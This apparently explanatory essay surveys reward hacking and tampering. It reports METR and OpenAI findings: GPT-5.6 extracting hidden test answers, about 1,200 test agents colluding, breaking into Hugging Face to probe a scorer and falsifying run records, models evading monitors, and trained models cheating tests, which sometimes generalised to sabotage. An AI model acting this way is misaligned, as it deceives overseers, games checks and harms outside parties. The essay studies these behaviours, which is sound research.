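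The Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside their range. Discarding runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it believes the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, which suggests that 270 hours is much too high. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

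METR describes two examples in which GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information it was not meant to have. In one, it learned about a task's hidden tests, and in the other it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model did not change the scorer in either example.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Nobody had set up these runs to invite cheating, but some tasks were impossible by accident because the weakness could not be exploited. The agents that began to look for a way to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

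METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They hesitated to use it because they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run to check that the agent had obtained the flag in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to fool or tamper with this second check, which led to the attack. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the second check, so the agents could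 have submitted their flags and passed.

The agents also investigated how to falsify the records of their own runs. METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly tampered with its log by removing markers. Unlike in that case, no part of the ExploitGym scorer seems to have read the falsified records, so changing them could not have raised a score.

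These numbers don't give a rate comparable to the others, because such a rate treats each agent as a separate trial, and these agents recruited and instructed one another. A single agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some of those that joined the attack might never have cheated alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models; if the total was 30,000, then 1,200 would be 4%. The records were also so long that METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

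### GPT-6 Astra and the planted flags

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go outside its task in similar circumstances. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the software that ran the test. An agent that failed at its assigned target could attack this software instead, which was easier but still took substantial effort. At maximum reasoning effort and without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same test, perhaps averaged over other levels of effort.

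OpenAI chose the problems to make cheating as tempting as possible, so 55.4% is weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. The zero is also uncertain, because a model that never cheats in 300 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 1%. OpenAI acknowledges that the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. It says it did not train Astra on planted flags, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

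Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, did not find it encouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had gone from a high rate to almost zero between the two models, Transformer reports. In June, before Astra's release, METR had raised a related concern that if future models misbehave much less in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection. The system card gives some support to this concern. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when told to try. But the card also includes some evidence against the concern, from a test that OpenAI built only after Astra's training was complete. When the models met a barrier such as a denied request for access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for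 Astra. If Astra had only learned to look good in tests, its rate might have been expected to be lower than 19%.

### What the agents changed

People who cite these cases as evidence that AI systems rewrite their own objectives tend to group them together. Sorting them by what the agent altered gives a different picture:

| Case | Rate | Built to invite cheating? | What the agent altered |
|---|---|---|---|
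| Anthropic, trained model | 45 of 32,768 trials | Yes | A reward function that was not training it |
| METR, o3 | 0.7% of HCAST runs, about 30% on RE-Bench | No | The scorer in some runs, nothing in others |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | 54% of 349 conflicting tasks | Yes | The test or its comparison in some runs, nothing in others |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | No rate published | No | Nothing, in the two examples described |
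| METR, Hugging Face incident | No meaningful rate | No | Records of runs, in about 7% of those evaluated |
| OpenAI, planted flags | 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0% for Astra | Yes | Nothing in the scoring rule; the agent sought a flag |

None of these sources reports that an agent changed a reward function while that function's output was training the agent. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, because the model edited code that computed a reward. But Anthropic never trained the model in that environment, so the edit had no effect on the model's parameters. In the other cases, the agents altered or got around code that graded a finished model.

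The absence of such a case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these counts could not have included one even if such cases were common. A model can change a live reward function only during training, and the counts all come from tests in which the score had no effect on the model. The developers are better placed to look because they have the reward code and the records of training runs. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident mentions earlier incidents in OpenAI's training, but these were outside the scope of its investigation.

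## Whether altering a score changes a system's goal

An agent that edits a test after its training has ended changes a grade but not its parameters. If it makes the same edit during training, the false grade can affect what it learns. People use "its own objective" to mean the scoring formula, the training signal or what the trained system pursues, so whether the edit changes the agent's goal depends on which they mean. Suppose engineers train a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and someone presses a button to reward it. The scoring formula gives 1 point for each item in the bin. The training signal is the number that reaches the learning program, which is wrong if someone presses the button by accident. The trained robot could pursue a clean floor, a full bin or the button. An accidental press changes the signal but not the formula, and it may or may not change what the robot pursues.

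### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

In one version of their grid world of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues let the agent change the reward formula itself. The reward at each step is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so d should be 1 and r should be −1. The program mistakenly starts with d = −1 and r = 1, which rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values. The grid also has a square for each value, and the agent can flip a value between 1 and −1 by standing on its square.

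Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond. Once everything is in place, three possible plans bring these rewards per step:

| Plan | Reward the agent receives | Reward by the starting values | Reward by the intended values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the values alone and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, flip d and gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

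An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that finds the best plan will flip the switch d, because it compares plans by the rewards it will actually receive. It then tries to increase a different function from the one it started with. The agent has chosen a real change of objective, although only in a small grid whose designers supplied the switch.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the conditions under which the designers expect the reward function to be correct, so the grid alone doesn't determine whether the flip is tampering. Here, the designers expect the agent to stay off the switches and not to walk around the user. Under this definition, an agent that walks around the user tampers with its reward function even if it never changes a value.

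In another version, the formula is correct, but it counts the diamonds in a picture of four nearby squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture. If it adds four and walks to the goal area, it receives the reward for four diamonds without moving any. This tampers with the function's inputs, much as H59 did when it added its name to Eurisko's lists of discoverers.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

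Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy for the first kind of tampering, which they trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. An ordinary agent planning at time k values a plan by

Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, and θₜ stands for the values in the reward function at that time. The remedy replaces θₜ with θₖ, the values at the moment of planning. The agent then compares plans by the "starting values" column of the table. Flipping d and gathering everything is worth only 1, while gathering the rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to flip d.

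But gathering rocks is still the wrong task, and whether the agent accepts the user's correction depends on how it predicts its own later actions. One version, like the realistic agent in the 2016 theorems, foresees that a correction would change those actions. It expects to gather the diamond after meeting the user, which is worth −1 by its starting values, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Another version plans as if its present function will guide everything it does later. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. This second version does the right thing because it ignores how its function will change, and it would adopt an accidental change to its values just as readily.

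Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a grid world where the agent can push a word that determines whether rocks or diamonds earn reward. The word is initially "diamonds", which the user wants, but the grid has more rocks. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper with the reward. The modified agent learned one estimate for future rocks and another for future diamonds, and acted on whichever matched the current word. It earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. The method requires an agent that can look up what its reward function would give for any outcome, but many learning programs receive only a number after each action.

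The remedy does not stop an agent from taping fake diamonds to its lens, because a function that counts diamonds in the picture would score that plan highly. Everitt and colleagues discuss applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the grid instead. An agent that has covered its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, since it may need to predict what it will see when the fakes come off. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent records 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and retraining reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). The same function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though nobody had edited it.

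### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The agents in these grid worlds pursue reward because their designers made them choose the plan with the most of it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many trained systems are different. In a note added in 2023, he limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. A simple version changes a parameter w by

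step size × reward × slope of the log probability of the action taken

Suppose the rubbish robot picks up an item with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and w starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5. It picks up the item and earns a reward of 1. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a step size of 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. The reward determined the size of the change, but the robot's network never received it as an input. If engineers switched the reward off after training, the robot would keep picking up rubbish.

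Turner then imagines that the robot finds out about the reward button. Its training has strengthened whatever led it to put rubbish away, not thoughts about a button it had never considered. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away would leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again instead. This applies Omohundro's argument for goal preservation to a learned goal. Exploration is the weak point, because a robot that pressed the button by chance early in training would learn to press it more. Turner accepts this and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

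Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward. This is his answer to the common objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that seek it. For example, if an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object it ever sees, seeking red objects works as well as seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a real case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right.

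Other critics dispute how broadly the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms predict the reward from each plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction, as the agents in the grid worlds do. Turner's note does not cover these algorithms.

The most serious reply is that training on many different tasks has more chances to strengthen a wish to score well than a wish specific to one task. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a wish to put rubbish in bins helps with one of them, but a wish to score well helps with all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning, whereas a model that wanted something else would first have to work out that earning reward would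 help it get what it wanted. Turner conceded in 2022 that broad training might strengthen reward-focused thinking, and that he had not analysed models that start from language training. That omission matters because a language model has already read about rewards and grading before its reinforcement learning begins.

Some evidence suggests that training encourages models to reason about grading. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies reasoning about scoring and oversight that goes beyond the task itself. OpenAI reports that this reasoning increased during some of the reinforcement learning that made o3 and newer models more capable. But a model whose only goal was to do a task well would also benefit from knowing how people would judge the result.

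*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why such evidence is hard to interpret. A wish for reward, a set of habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all lead to behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research notes that a "motivation" in this model summarises how a system acts, without making a claim about a mechanism inside it. To tell these motivations apart, researchers need situations in which reward and task conflict. Turner proposes such a test by defining a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

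### Models that fall short of their objective

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that any kind of training reliably produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. They call this belief in training the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It holds only if the trained model has the lowest possible loss on the situations it will actually encounter, and they give three reasons why the model won't achieve this.

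Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.0. The best model with the chosen design might reach only 1.2, because no design can represent every function. Training data are limited, so the model that fits them best might have a real loss of 1.5. Computing time is also limited, so training stops at a slightly different model with a loss of 1.6. The total gap of 0.6 consists of an approximation error of 0.2, an estimation error of 0.3 and an optimisation error of 0.1.

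Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be negative, but the optimisation error can be. Training that stops early may find a model with a real loss of 1.4, which is lower than that of the exact best fit to the limited data. People often stop training early for this reason. Maier and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake, because a gap of 0.4 would remain.

The gap alone doesn't show that a model pursues something else, since the model may be aiming at the objective and falling short. Stronger evidence comes from models that learn the wrong rule from limited data. In one of the paper's examples, a vision model learns to associate insects with the leaves behind them. It does well on ordinary photographs but may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. More accurate optimisation on the same photographs would not necessarily remove this rule, since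 many rules can fit a finite set of examples. The paper also argues that developers will lose control of general-purpose AI unless they limit how strongly they optimise it. That conclusion requires further assumptions about what capable agents would do, such as resisting people who try to restrict them.

Maier and colleagues also mention, but leave out of their main argument, the case of a model that changes its own training data. A recommendation system can influence what its users like, and their new choices become its next training data. The loss formula may stay the same, but the same parameters can receive a different loss because the users have changed. This resembles overwriting the data point (1, 2) in the first example of training, except that the system causes the change through its ordinary work.

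### One edited test in two settings

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026 by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, describes experiments in which models could cheat on programming problems. A response earned 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format, and 4 more if its program also passed the tests. One way to cheat was to redefine equality so that any answer passed, which gave a correctly formatted response all 5 points even if its program was wrong. Agents also used this trick in ImpossibleBench.

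If a model with frozen parameters changes its recorded score from 1 point to 5 during an evaluation, its parameters stay the same, so the next session starts with the same model. The edit may still influence the rest of the current session, because the model can read what it has already written. Developers who trust the record might also release the wrong model.

During training, the same 5 points help determine the next update. Golechha and colleagues used a method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail honestly and earn 1 point each, while the eighth cheats and earns 5. The average is 1.5, so the cheating attempt is 3.5 above average and each honest one is 0.5 below. The update makes cheating more likely and the honest attempts less likely. If all eight had failed honestly, their rewards would have been equal and produced no update. Cheating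 therefore has more influence on updates when problems are hard, and they found that moving to harder problems produced cheating more consistently.

The formula gives 4 points for the tests and 1 for the format in both settings. A lasting edit that raised the 4 to 40 would change the objective for every later update, but redefining equality only gives the existing formula a false result. So a model can alter a score during training, and come to behave differently as a result, without its objective function changing.

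### What models learn from rewarded cheating

The model might learn only to redefine equality, or it might learn to cheat in general. Researchers have also looked for emergent misalignment, a worse possibility in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. In the original example, a model that learned to write insecure code then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

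MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that rewarding a model for cheating can have this effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they told models about ways to cheat, through prompts or invented documents, and then trained them in the company's real coding environments. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three measures reduced the effect: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

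In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models by imitation instead of reward, using invented conversations in which an assistant cheats. Many of the conversations were unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the models also cheated on new tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways.

Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with public models. In one setting, the prompt described three ways to cheat and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most of the training settings. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats, and the later prompts didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this setting, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models then gave misaligned responses at these rates:

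| Model and run | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Two sets of questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% and 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% and 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% and 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% and 1.5% | 5.7% |

Most of the effect in the worst run came from a single test. The overall figures equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, so they seem to include two discarded tests as zeros. Averaging over only the four remaining tests would raise that run's figure to about 19%, but it wouldn't change the low rates on the other three tests.

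As a control, Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after learning to cheat than after the control training. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its control model had also become slightly misaligned. The invented documents may also explain some of the effect, since they raised the overall score of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this with their own model.

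Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and another public model, Kimi K2.5, without the documents. They used a wider range of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one environment designed to prevent any single trick from always working, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. Yet their rates of broader misalignment were about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

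Both models did become misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate insecure code. The missing documents could explain why their result differs from Anthropic's, but MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment when they used only prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results also bear on whether trained systems pursue reward. A model that generally sought reward should have looked for exploits wherever it could gain from them. In a maze task, the trained models could have found the file that computed the reward, but they usually didn't search for it. On the few occasions when they found it, they exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. How far such a preference generalizes may depend on the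 model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with Olmo 7B, and it learned to cheat with all of them. Inoculation prompts are meant to reduce misalignment, but the highest rates on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption occurred with them, though the differences were not clear. Yudelson and Ivanov did the reverse by telling a model that had already learned to cheat that cheating was evil. It cheated less for a short time and then returned to its old rate, without becoming misaligned in other ways.

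A model that rarely gives misaligned answers on standard tests can also be misaligned in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code. In a separate experiment, training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect. Inoculation prompts prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar prompts could later trigger it, even if they had the opposite meaning. The trigger had a weaker effect when the model trained on its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning.

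Dubiński and colleagues trained their models by imitation, so the results may not carry over to cheating learned through reward. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment that depended on context in a model that had received safety training after learning to cheat. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained might likewise behave worse on prompts that closely resemble their training tasks than on the standard tests.
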